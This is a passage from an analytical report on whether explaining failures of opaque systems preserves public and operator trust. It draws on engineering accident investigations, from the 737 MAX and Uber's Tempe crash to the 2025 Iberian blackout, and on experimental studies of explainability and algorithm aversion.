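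The company could then fix the code and send the fix to other utilities with the same software. Besides the bug, the task force blamed the blackout on untrimmed trees, FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own grid, and a regional coordinator whose monitoring tools were not working properly that afternoon.

The first of the task force's 46 recommendations was to make reliability standards mandatory. Congress did so in 2005, and NERC's standards became enforceable in 2007. The task force wanted operators to have better tools and to know when those tools had failed, and nobody proposed running grids without alarm software.

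### Toyota's unintended acceleration

In August 2009, a Lexus sped out of control near San Diego, killing an off-duty police officer and three members of his family. A floor mat had trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota recalled millions of cars, first over floor mats and a few months later over pedals that could stick. Many drivers instead suspected the electronic throttle, in which sensors and software replace the cable between pedal and engine.

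At the request of the US road safety agency, NASA engineers spent ten months investigating the throttle. They examined more than 280,000 lines of code and bombarded cars with electromagnetic radiation. In February 2011 they reported that they had found no electronic fault that could cause the large throttle openings drivers described. They added that this did not rule out an electronic cause, because the system was too complex for anyone to prove there was none. The US transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, left out that qualification when he announced that electronics were not to blame.

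Toyota could fix the mats and pedals because it knew what was wrong with them. It also added a brake override, which cuts engine power if the driver presses both pedals. An override can help when a mat opens the throttle and also with many kinds of electronic fault, so Toyota didn't need to settle the argument over the cause before fitting it.

Toyota's US sales fell slightly in 2010 while the market grew 11 percent, and they recovered strongly in 2012. NASA's report did not end the dispute. In 2013, an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a fatal crash after a software expert for the plaintiffs, who had studied the source code, testified that a fault could have opened the throttle. In 2014, Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal charge of misleading the public about the mats and pedals.

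### Samsung's Galaxy Note 7

Samsung began selling the Galaxy Note 7 phone on August 19, 2016, and batteries started catching fire within days. On September 2 the company stopped sales, blamed batteries from one supplier, and offered replacement phones with batteries from another. By early October the replacements were catching fire too. One filled an airliner's cabin with smoke while passengers were boarding in Louisville, Kentucky.

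The first diagnosis had taken two weeks and was too narrow. A fuller one took until January 2017. Samsung's engineers charged and discharged about 200,000 phones and 30,000 separate batteries, and three outside testing firms investigated independently. They found two unrelated faults. In the first supplier's batteries, the outer pouch was too small and bent an electrode at one corner. In the second supplier's, rough welds could pierce the insulation between the electrodes. Either fault could cause a short circuit.

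Once Samsung knew what to look for, it added X-ray inspection and other checks to its battery testing and left more room for the battery in later phones. In July 2017 it even sold leftover Note 7s in South Korea with new, smaller batteries.

US regulators had recalled 1.9 million of the phones and banned them from aircraft, and Samsung had ended production in October 2016. Its next main model sold well the following spring, and Samsung remained the world's largest phone maker. The replacement phones were a useful test of Samsung's first explanation, which implied that phones with the other supplier's batteries would be safe, but they caught fire within weeks.

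### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

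Boeing described the danger of a false reading in a bulletin to airlines eight days after the first crash, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made the recommended procedure compulsory the next day. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer as many as 15 fatal crashes over its life if Boeing did not correct the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Indonesian investigators published their full report a year after the first crash and listed nine contributing factors, including a badly calibrated replacement sensor and the absence of MCAS from the pilots' manuals.

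Boeing rewrote MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and never pushes harder than the pilots can pull back. The FAA also required simulator training.

Authorities around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash. The FAA's grounding lasted 20 months. In December 2020, Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers, and a month later Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Other countries' authorities had once largely accepted the FAA's approvals, but European and Canadian regulators carried out their own reviews before they let the aircraft fly again.

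### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. The safety driver had been watching a video on her phone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published an outline of what the software had done two months after the crash, and its full findings in November 2019, 18 months later. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but waited another second, because Uber's engineers had added a delay to stop the car from braking at false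 alarms. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving.

Uber corrected each of these decisions. It made the software keep an object's past positions when the label changed, removed the delay, and left the factory braking system on. In a simulation of the crash, the revised software began to brake more than four seconds before the point of impact.

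Arizona suspended Uber's tests. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh nine months after the crash, at first with two employees in each car. It sold its self-driving unit in 2020. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety management as a contributing factor. It also criticised Arizona's lack of oversight and asked federal regulators to require companies to submit safety assessments, which had been voluntary. In 2021 the road safety agency began requiring companies to report crashes of automated vehicles.

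### The Iberian blackout, April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The cause was excessive voltage, which had never before caused a blackout in Europe. Part of the current on a grid only moves energy back and forth between pieces of equipment, and engineers call this reactive power. If generators and other equipment absorb too little of it, voltage rises. Many Spanish generators disconnected to avoid damage from the high voltage, and those that had been absorbing reactive power stopped. This pushed the voltage higher, and more generators disconnected.

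According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by the European association of grid operators, the three main groups of generators disconnected within 20 seconds. Spain's links to France and Morocco disconnected four seconds later. Automatic load shedding began but could not help, because cutting off customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage further.

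A panel of 49 experts, led by two engineers from unaffected countries, published a factual account five months after the blackout and its final report after almost eleven, on March 20, 2026. The panel found no single root cause. Solar and wind plants did not adjust their reactive power to the voltage, several conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and operators had to switch some equipment by hand. Spain's limit of 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, also left little margin before generators disconnected.

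The panel made 23 recommendations, 13 of which directly address the root causes, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). The experts said the necessary technology already exists. Meanwhile, Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, had stabilised the grid by running more gas plants. The regulator cut the company's 2025 performance bonus by 84 percent because of this and poor forecasts, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026).

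The explanation has not ended the argument over blame. In April 2026, the regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and power companies (Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026)). Three months after the final report, the big utilities were still accusing the grid operator of scheduling too few conventional plants that day (Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026)). By early December, the regulator had calculated the first fines, for minor breaches (El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026)).

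### The Airbus A320 recall, November 2025

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched nose-down and dropped for a few seconds. The crew diverted to Tampa, and Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025) reports 15 injuries.

Airbus (2025) announced 29 days later that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, says the most likely cause was a single high-energy particle that flipped a bit in a computer's memory. Such a particle leaves little evidence, so the cause may never be confirmed.

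The engineers had found the weakness that let a flipped bit move the aircraft, so they did not need to identify the particle that flipped it. According to EASA, a software update had introduced the weakness. Airlines could therefore reinstall the previous version on most of the affected aircraft, though some needed different hardware.

EASA made the change compulsory the same day for about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service (Reuters, *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident*, 2025). By December 1, Airbus said fewer than 100 still needed it. Airlines cancelled or delayed some flights over a weekend but kept flying the A320. EASA later replaced its emergency directive with one that gives airlines more ways to comply.

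### Faulty parts and faulty arrangements

In several of these cases, investigators could explain what a component had done long before they could explain why the wider system had failed. Boeing knew within eight days what a false sensor reading could do, but Indonesian investigators took a year to explain how the aircraft's design, maintenance and manuals had allowed it to cause a crash. The NTSB knew after two months how the Uber car had labelled Herzberg, but took another 18 months to finish examining Uber itself.

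Findings about the whole system usually protect against more failures than findings about a single part. Replacing NORAD's faulty chip would have fixed only that chip, but after NORAD took the missile counts out of its routine messages, a fault in the same equipment could no longer turn a line check into an attack warning by altering a few digits. The National Security Archive summarises an objection by Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, that defence officials blamed a 46-cent chip or a wrongly loaded tape when the deeper fault lay in how they had designed and organised the warning system. GAO came close to agreeing when it attributed the alarms to faulty procedures and insufficient software checks on outgoing messages.

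This matters for opaque models because a system-level explanation is often possible even if nobody can explain the model. The second utility's investigator, for example, can see without understanding the network that a frequency check was missing. Similarly, in 1980 Hartinger could not say how the test data had reached the live displays, but a separate test centre would remove the danger whatever the route.

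But people who know only the arrangement cannot judge how often the part will fail, or whether two copies of it will fail together. The Iberian panel could build a system-level account because it could find out how the parts behaved. Its experts compared generators' protection settings, which are numbers an engineer can look up and change, with the rules and found that many deviated. If neural networks had controlled when some of those generators disconnected, the panel would have had to infer their behaviour from recordings of one very unusual morning and any tests the owners could run afterwards.

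### A phone that can burn

The usual distinction between a phone and a power grid comes down to the kind of harm their failures cause. Samsung's customers would have tolerated a Note 7 that crashed once a week, and few would have asked why. But a few dozen fires brought in regulators and outside laboratories, although nobody was known to have died. Toyota was also selling a consumer product when the US government had NASA examine its code.

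Physical danger led regulators to demand more, but US authorities could force Samsung to take the phones back without knowing about the bent electrodes. Samsung also had a commercial reason to find the cause, because it wanted to sell another phone with a similar battery a few months later. A grid operator or a nuclear command has an even stronger reason to find the cause of a failure, since it can't withdraw the system and must usually run it again the next morning.

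People forgive unexplained failures in consumer products when a failure wastes only a minute, but the two recalls show that this tolerance has limits. For AI in phones, this suggests that tolerance could shrink quickly once a model controls something that can injure people, such as a car, a lock or a medical device.

### An explanation that destroyed trust

In both the 737 MAX and the A320, a fault in flight-control software pushed the nose down, and the manufacturer could describe the problem within about a month. The 737 MAX fleet was grounded for 20 months, but almost all of the A320 fleet was back in normal service within days.

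Much of the difference is due to the deaths. The MAX crashes killed 346 people, and no one died on the JetBlue flight. Airbus could also go back to the previous software version, while Boeing had to write and test a new one. The content of the explanation probably mattered too. A particle striking a memory chip is bad luck, even if the software should have coped with it, whereas the explanation of MCAS was largely about Boeing's decisions. Boeing had let the program control the aircraft's pitch based on one sensor, underestimated the danger of a malfunction, and left the program out of the manuals. As people learned more about the accidents, they had more reason to doubt Boeing and the FAA.

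That loss of trust was justified, because a good explanation can reveal that a system or its maker never deserved trust. An organisation that promotes explainable AI mainly to win public confidence may therefore be disappointed. An honest explanation most benefits the people who would otherwise have kept relying on the system.

The MAX also shows that knowing a cause doesn't prevent a repeat unless someone acts on it. Boeing and the FAA understood the mechanism well enough in November 2018 to warn every airline, and the FAA had its estimate of future crashes a month later. The second aircraft crashed in March 2019. An opaque program would have made their job harder, but that winter they knew enough about the cause and were still unwilling to ground the aircraft.

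In the A320 case, regulators acted on a weaker explanation and after a smaller accident. They ordered the change before anyone had died, when the particle was still a likely inference.

### What Uber's logs could explain

Of the eight cases, only Uber's involved the kind of opaque model that worries critics, a machine-learning system that recognised objects. The car had recorded what its sensors detected, how the software labelled each object and what path it predicted. By reading these records in order, NTSB investigators could see where the process went wrong without needing to examine the model's inner workings.

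The investigators succeeded because the faults were in ordinary code around the network and could be described briefly and corrected. A programmer had written the rule that discarded an object's history, and another rule imposed the one-second delay. Uber's designers had also not planned for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crossing.

The logs did not show why the network kept reclassifying a woman with a bicycle. The NTSB could leave that question open, because a car that kept a record of her movements would probably have braked however it classified her. Good engineering around a network can make its individual mistakes matter less, and this is strong evidence that investigators can explain an accident even when it involves an opaque model.

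The method works only if engineers divide the task into stages and record what passes between them. Some newer driving systems use a single network that turns camera images into steering and braking. Such a car can still record its images and commands, but it may have no list of labelled objects or predicted paths in between. An investigator would then have only the inputs and a wrong output, like the man with 400 grid measurements. The Uber case therefore gives a utility or military command that is buying an AI system a reason to require intermediate records in the contract, since nobody can add them after an accident.

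### What selected cases cannot show

These eight failures are a biased sample. Explained failures are easier to write about, because investigators who find a cause publish a long report with a timeline, while those who don't leave less to describe. A collection of famous investigations will therefore make causes look easier to find, and finding them look more useful, than is typical. Hindsight adds to the bias. The rule that discarded Herzberg's tracking history looked like an obvious mistake once the NTSB had pointed to it, but Uber's engineers had driven with it for a long time.

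These cases also lack a comparison group. To learn whether explanations restore trust, a researcher would need pairs of failures with similar harm and publicity, one explained and one not. The cases here differ in other ways too. Samsung recovered after a full explanation, but it also gave refunds and released a new model. In Spain, the dispute over the blackout has continued despite a long technical explanation, but there are also large sums of money at stake and a political fight over renewables and nuclear power, which The Citizen's *'Perfect storm' behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) describes. In April 2026, a member of a parliamentary committee was still asking the head of Iberdrola's Spanish business whether the recordings of calls between Red Eléctrica and the power companies should be made public in full (Congreso de los Diputados (2026)).

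The cases closest to an unexplained failure don't support the claim that such a failure destroys trust. NORAD kept its computers after Hartinger's investigators failed to reproduce the 1979 alarm, and Americans went on buying Toyotas while the argument about the throttle continued. Outside these eight cases, airlines kept flying the Boeing 777 after Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in 2014 with 239 people on board, although investigators never established why it disappeared.

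However, continued use is poor evidence of trust. The United States had no other missile-warning system to switch to. It kept using this one even while Brown doubted its main computers and had NORAD run it on a backup with different hardware and software. Households can't choose a different grid either. Car buyers and air passengers can choose, but they also had years of good performance from the same models to go on, and Toyota could give its buyers at least two mechanical causes.

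The cases also do not show how the public would react to a blackout or a false missile warning caused by a model nobody could explain, because no such event is on record. Seven of the eight failures involved hardware, conventional software or human organisation. In the eighth, the opaque model was one stage in a process that engineers had otherwise written by hand.

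## What surveys and experiments show about public trust

Researchers can't find pairs of real accidents that differ only in whether they were explained, so they use hypothetical cases. They describe an AI system to a few hundred people, randomly vary one detail and compare the answers. The drawback is that participants judge the system without experiencing a real failure, such as a power cut.

### Before anything goes wrong

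Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with 2,475 people for *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. In the first, 170 Americans each read 20 short descriptions of AI in use, ranging from photo sorting to parole review, and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that the AI be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". Explainable meant that someone could put the decision in non-technical terms, a lower standard than an accident investigator needs. The median rating was 5 for parole, 3 for political news and 2 for organising pictures.

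Half of the participants read about systems that only advised a person, and the other half read about systems that decided alone. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. Governments' main promise about nuclear command is that a human will decide. If the result also holds for nuclear command, that promise alone wouldn't make people care less about how the system arrived at its advice.

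The team repeated the study with 258 Americans and 246 Britons who matched their countries' populations in age, sex and ethnicity. The average rating was 3.7 in both countries. Independent raters had sorted the uses by their stakes, and participants rated high-stakes uses about 1.5 points higher than low-stakes ones. They also rated uses that involve distributing something scarce, such as jobs or medical care, about 0.6 points higher.

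But parole differs from a photo album in many ways besides the stakes, so the next study held the use constant and changed the stakes. Its 84 participants read about AI that allocates vaccines, sends rescuers after a hurricane, reviews insurance claims, hires staff or gives airline seats to standby passengers. Each case came in four versions. In the vaccine case, for example, the flu was either mild or deadly, and the vaccine was either plentiful or very limited. High stakes raised the rating by 0.85 points (0.33 standard deviations, a fairly small effect), and scarcity raised it by 0.49 points (0.19 standard deviations). Shedding load on a power network during an emergency would presumably involve both high stakes and scarcity, since it can endanger people and requires choosing who goes without power.

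None of these participants had to give up accuracy to get explainability. In another study, 261 people rated the importance of explainability for systems that were right 60, 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, and the average rating stayed above 3.7 at every level. The researchers then asked people to trade one against the other on a slider that ran from a "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" AI to the reverse. A group of 112 people and a later group of 1,344 both favoured accuracy, by about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. High stakes barely strengthened this preference, adding 0.12 standard deviations in the smaller study and 0.06 in the larger one.

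The slider also made it hard to choose explainability over accuracy, because its explainable end was an AI that was "not at all accurate", which few people would want distributing vaccines. The answers are therefore weak evidence of whether people would give up two percentage points of accuracy for a system that engineers can explain. Nussberger and colleagues add that defining accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes may have made it more attractive.

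The researchers still find this tendency worrying. They use the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term "intellectual debt" for answers that people accept without understanding them. Such debt is most dangerous where many systems interact, as they do on a power grid, and participants were, if anything, more willing to accept such answers where a failure would do the most harm.

### Thirty-six jurors and four decisions

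*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. The organisers chose 18 people for each jury to resemble the English population and paid each of them £500. The jurors questioned expert witnesses, argued in small groups and voted. They had five days to consider the subject, whereas most survey participants spend a few minutes on it.

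For each of four decisions, the jurors chose among three systems. The first followed written rules and gave full explanations, but was less accurate than a human expert. The second, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), was as accurate as the expert and gave partial explanations. The third used deep learning and was more accurate than the expert, but gave no explanations. The votes, out of 36, were as follows:

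| Decision | Full explanation, below expert accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, above expert accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Assessing an offender | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' comments suggest that this pattern depended on what someone could do with an explanation. The stakes can't account for it, because they are high for an offender as well as for a patient. A stroke patient needs the right treatment at once, and one group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, when "you just need to know that you won". But a rejected job applicant can use the reasons to do better next time, and an offender can dispute them. Jurors also suspected that past hiring and policing had left biases in the data, which an explanation might expose.

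One juror wrote that explaining a kidney match was "only relevant for cases that go wrong and an enquiry is launched". Most electricity customers would probably feel the same way about the power grid, since few people want an explanation when their power is working.

People may want accuracy from a grid's AI in some situations and explanations in others. When the AI has a tenth of a second to save the system, only a correct decision helps, as with a stroke. But if it keeps blacking out the same neighbourhoods, residents will suspect bias and want reasons they can dispute. A utility surveying the public would have to ask about both situations.

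The results are also uncertain because there were only 36 jurors. On job applicants, the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle one. For healthcare, jurors heard from people close to the patients, including someone waiting for a kidney, but for the other two decisions they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would be using the system. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in witnesses may have swayed the votes.

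The jurors also had to accept the accuracy levels as given. The organisers told them that the deep-learning system was more accurate than the experts, so they didn't have to consider how this had been established. For a model that warns of nuclear attack, establishing its accuracy would be the hard part.

### After an error

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed people a failure, which neither project above did. In the first of five studies, participants played an admissions officer and forecast how successful past business students had been. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results. Others saw only their own forecasts, both sets, or neither. Each participant then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for the next ten students, and earned $1 for every forecast that came close enough.

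The model outperformed the humans in all five studies, which had 2,367 participants in total. Yet people who had watched it work, and had therefore seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. This is a problem for a utility whose best argument for its neural network is that fewer people lose power over ten years.

People don't start out hostile to algorithms, however. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which people followed advice more closely if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, although they couldn't see how the algorithm worked. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that seeing an algorithm make a mistake damages trust more than not knowing how it works.

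Besides explanation, some control over an algorithm can limit the damage to trust. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Control-room operators might be able to adjust an AI tool's output, but households can't.

A failure can also damage trust in systems that had nothing to do with it. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people. Participants learned, sometimes from real news articles, that an algorithm or an official had made a mistake in government work such as allocating disability benefits. They then judged how likely a different algorithm or official was to fail. Participants generalised more from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm than from one official's failure to another official, because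 they saw algorithms as much alike.

On this evidence, a blackout caused by one utility's neural network could reduce public trust in a neighbouring utility's model, even if the two models were unrelated. That would be unfair, but it would be sensible to lose some trust if both utilities had bought the same model. An explanation of the failure could help people tell these cases apart, just as the relay investigator's list showed which other relays were at risk. This may be the best reason to expect explanations to protect public trust, but the experiments on transference did not test it.

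### Explanation, apology or silence

*Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025) comes closer to testing explanations. In this experiment, 294 South Koreans went through three rounds of advice from a human or an AI adviser. The first round went well for everyone. In the second, about two thirds received bad advice and their imaginary fund lost money. Half of these people then read an explanation that attributed the loss to a slump in biotech shares, global interest rates and too much money in one sector, and gave guidance on how to treat later advice.

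The mistake lowered trust by about 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, compared with people who had kept getting good advice. Han and Ko conclude that explanations repaired the damage, and their statistical test of this is significant, but the averages give it weaker support. Trust rose from 4.50 in the first round to 4.75 in the third among people who had read the explanation, and from 4.55 to 4.73 among those who had not. The two groups started and finished almost level, so the difference that the test detected must come from the second round, and it had nearly disappeared after one more round of advice.

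These averages combine human and AI advisers, and the type of adviser made no significant difference to how trust fell and recovered. This result doesn't fit well with the idea that people judge machines more harshly than humans for a mistake, although Dietvorst and his colleagues' participants had real money at stake, unlike Han and Ko's.

Most other experiments on repairing trust use robots that make a mistake, such as fetching the wrong item, and then say something about it. Esterwood and Robert of the University of Michigan pooled 22 such studies, with 3,763 participants, all of which compared trying to repair trust with not trying. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was small. Esterwood calls it "so small that it's not practically meaningful" in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, a university news article by Hindi (2025).

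Some responses to a robot's failure can be worse for trust than silence. Denial was worse in some of the experiments that *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reports the same of a promise to improve when the robot then failed again. That paper ranks an explanation combined with an apology among the most effective responses and describes physical repair, in which the robot fixes the problem, as promising. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf compared apology, denial and compensation in the laboratory, and denial made people the most uncomfortable.

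Explanations and apologies are hard to compare because an apology can include an explanation. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists an explanation as one of six possible parts of an apology, along with regret, an admission of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise and a request for forgiveness. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that chatbot users generally preferred explanatory apologies to routine or empathic ones. But every chatbot in that study apologised, so the result doesn't show whether users need an apology at all.

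How well trust recovers also depends on the cause given for the failure. In a navigation task described in *When Robots Say No* (2025), trust recovered best when the robot attributed its failure to outside factors and worst when it attributed it to a lack of integrity. This matches the contrast between the A320, where Airbus could point to solar radiation, and the 737 MAX. The finding also implies that companies have an incentive to look for an outside cause when their products fail.

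*WSM-Aware HRI* reports that explanations, like apologies and promises, restore less trust as failures accumulate. A utility's customers would probably accept an explanation for one mistaken blackout, but by the third they would want the blackouts to stop.

### Opinion surveys on grids and weapons

Opinion surveys reach far more people than experiments, but many cover AI in general. In their psychology review, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have to ask which AI people trust, and to do what. They cite a global survey of 48,340 people in which almost half were willing to trust AI overall. Respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI for managing staff, but none of these uses is much like running a power grid.

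The review reports that people strongly distrust autonomous weapons in military strikes, largely because they see them as less moral, not because they doubt the weapons would work. A preprint that Everett and colleagues cite compared 20 AI systems and found that perceived performance better predicted trust in Google Maps, while perceived morality better predicted trust in autonomous killer drones.

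If people view AI in nuclear command as they view the drones, explaining how a warning model sorts missile tracks would not address their main objection. They may view AI that runs a power grid more as they view Google Maps, in which case a good track record would matter more. Both comparisons are guesses until researchers ask people about these uses directly.

Answers also vary by country. A systematic review that Everett and colleagues describe put average trust in AI at 47 out of 100 in Spain and 80 in Malaysia, though people in different countries may use the scale differently. Much of the evidence above comes from Americans, Britons and South Koreans.

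People's stated trust in AI is a poor guide to how they act. Some say they trust an AI system and then don't use it. In one cross-cultural study, participants said they trusted moral advice from AI less than advice from humans, but changed their minds about equally in response to both. Likewise, someone who tells a pollster that they distrust their utility's AI may still turn down the heating when the utility asks, which would matter more during a blackout than their stated distrust.

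### Trust in a system that does not deserve it

More trust has so far counted as success, but critics of explainable AI object that this is the wrong measure, because an explanation can raise trust in a bad system. The experiments do little to rule this out. Participants usually can't check whether an explanation is true, and in Han and Ko's study the researchers wrote the explanation themselves. Such experiments measure how persuasive an explanation is.

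In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) had 15 people work with two AI models that recommended whether to approve loans. One was right about 90 percent of the time and the other, which Sunny had deliberately made worse, about 65 percent. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones. Participants were also more accepting of the less accurate model if they could follow its reasoning, which illustrates the danger that explanations can lead people to accept an unreliable system. The experiment is weak evidence of that danger because it had only about four people per type of explanation.

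People can also claim that an algorithm is hard to explain as an excuse. Nussberger and colleagues recall that when a Covid-19 vaccine scheme put administrators ahead of frontline health workers, officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", which was actually a fairly simple formula written by hand.

Explanation doesn't work very well as a way to win trust. Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a correlation of 0.196 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it (95 percent confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). They call this moderate, but differences in explainability are associated with only about 4 percent of the variation in trust. The correlation also can't show whether explainability causes trust, since people who already like a system may rate everything about it more highly.

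One study that Atf and Lewis describe suggests where some of the other 96 percent comes from. Residents of a Vienna district helped design a tool that showed their carbon footprints. They appreciated the detailed breakdown of the calculations, but it hardly changed their view of the tool. They trusted it mostly because researchers had made it rather than a for-profit company. This supports the suspicion that the public relies on explanations mainly at second hand.

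Everett and colleagues reply to the objection that the goal should be for people to trust a system as much as it deserves, so a good explanation of a bad system should lower trust. They cite experiments in which people relied too heavily on AI when making risky financial decisions or telling enemy fighters from civilians. Atf and Lewis make a related distinction between "trust enforcement", which is presenting selected information so that people will trust, and "trust empowerment", which is giving people what they need to make up their own minds.

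This is the right goal, and testing it would require an experiment with both a sound system and a faulty one. The explanation would succeed only if it widened the margin by which people trusted the sound system over the faulty one. Sunny's experiment included both systems but had far too few participants.

A weakness of this reply is that matching trust to trustworthiness requires knowing how trustworthy the system is, which members of the public can't find out for a grid or a warning network. They can only decide whose judgement to accept. If a utility published friendly explanations but didn't let outsiders test its network, its customers would have no way to check whether it deserved their trust.

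### The experiment still to run

None of the studies above directly tests whether an unexplained failure reduces trust more in infrastructure than in a consumer device. Nussberger and colleagues varied the stakes but did not show participants a failure. Han and Ko showed a failure and varied the explanation, but only for investment advice. Longoni and colleagues compared algorithms with officials.

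A direct test would need four groups. Two would read about a failure in a phone and two about a failure in a power grid, and in each pair only one group would learn the cause. The claim predicts that withholding the cause lowers trust more for the grid than for the phone. Almost everyone would probably lose more trust over the grid, and many would prefer to hear the cause, but neither result would settle whether the claim is right. If withholding the cause lowers trust by 0.2 points for the phone maker and 0.6 for the utility, the claim gains support, but if it lowers trust by 0.4 for both, the claim fails, no matter how angry people are about the blackout.

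Such a difference between differences is hard to detect. If it were a fifth of a standard deviation, about the size of the scarcity effect on ratings of explainability, researchers would need roughly 780 people in each of four groups, or more than 3,100 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of finding it. That is more than twice as many people as in the largest study by Nussberger and colleagues, but an online survey could easily recruit them.

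Studies would also have to separate the type of system from the amount of harm, for instance by including a harmful failure outside infrastructure, such as a phone that catches fire, and a minor failure within it, such as a two-second blackout. Otherwise, people might seem to be responding to the involvement of infrastructure when they are only responding to the danger.

People say that explanations matter more when more is at stake. But in the one experiment here that measured trust in an adviser before and after a mistake, trust fell by nearly a whole point after the mistake, and an explanation made almost no difference a round later. If people react to grid failures the same way, a utility would lose a lot of trust after an unexplained failure, mainly because of the failure itself rather than the lack of an explanation.

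A utility could learn more about public trust from a field experiment than from any survey. After a real relay misoperation, it could send an explanation of the cause to a randomly chosen half of the affected households and its usual notice to the other half. It could then count how many households in each group cut their consumption the next time it asked them to.

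## What explanations do for operators in control rooms

If an AI system misreads the state of the grid or recommends the wrong action, the control-room operator may be the last person who could notice and prevent a failure. Advocates of explanations hope they will help operators reject bad advice without also rejecting good advice. Researchers can test this by deliberately making a system give wrong advice and counting how many people follow it.

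### What engineers can already inspect

Grid engineers have a good way to check the state estimator, one of their most important programs. Along with its best-fit voltages and flows, it gives a residual for each reading, which is the measured value minus the estimated one.

Suppose one line feeds a substation and two lines carry the power away. The meter on the incoming line reads 300 megawatts (MW), and the meters on the outgoing lines read 180 MW and 70 MW, so 50 MW seems to be missing. A meter at the far end of the second outgoing line reads 120 MW. If the meters are normally as accurate as each other and the lines lose almost nothing, the best fit puts 290 MW on the incoming line, 190 MW on the first outgoing line and 100 MW on the second. The 70 MW reading is 30 MW below its estimate and the others are off by at most 20 MW, so the software drops the 70 MW reading and recalculates. The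 other three readings now agree exactly, and an engineer knows which meter to have repaired.

NERC used these residuals as a comparison for machine learning in a November 2024 white paper. An opaque model produces nothing similar. A post-hoc explanation might show that the 70 MW reading influenced the model's output more than any other, but not that the reading was wrong.

The white paper also describes how operators can gradually stop checking recommendations and just press the button. For example, if a tool makes 20 recommendations a shift and each takes three minutes to check, the operator spends an hour per shift checking. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, the operator will see a wrong one about once every 50 shifts, after 50 hours of checking. An operator who stops checking will probably go weeks without accepting a wrong recommendation, and will have more time for other work.

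### What utilities know about their own AI

Some utilities may not even have the records needed to explain what an AI system did. One expert told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that most utilities could not work out afterwards which data an AI system had used, what it had done and why (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*). This is one person's opinion, but if it is right, many utilities are worse off than the utility whose neural network blacked out 20,000 homes, because the investigator in that case had all 400 inputs.

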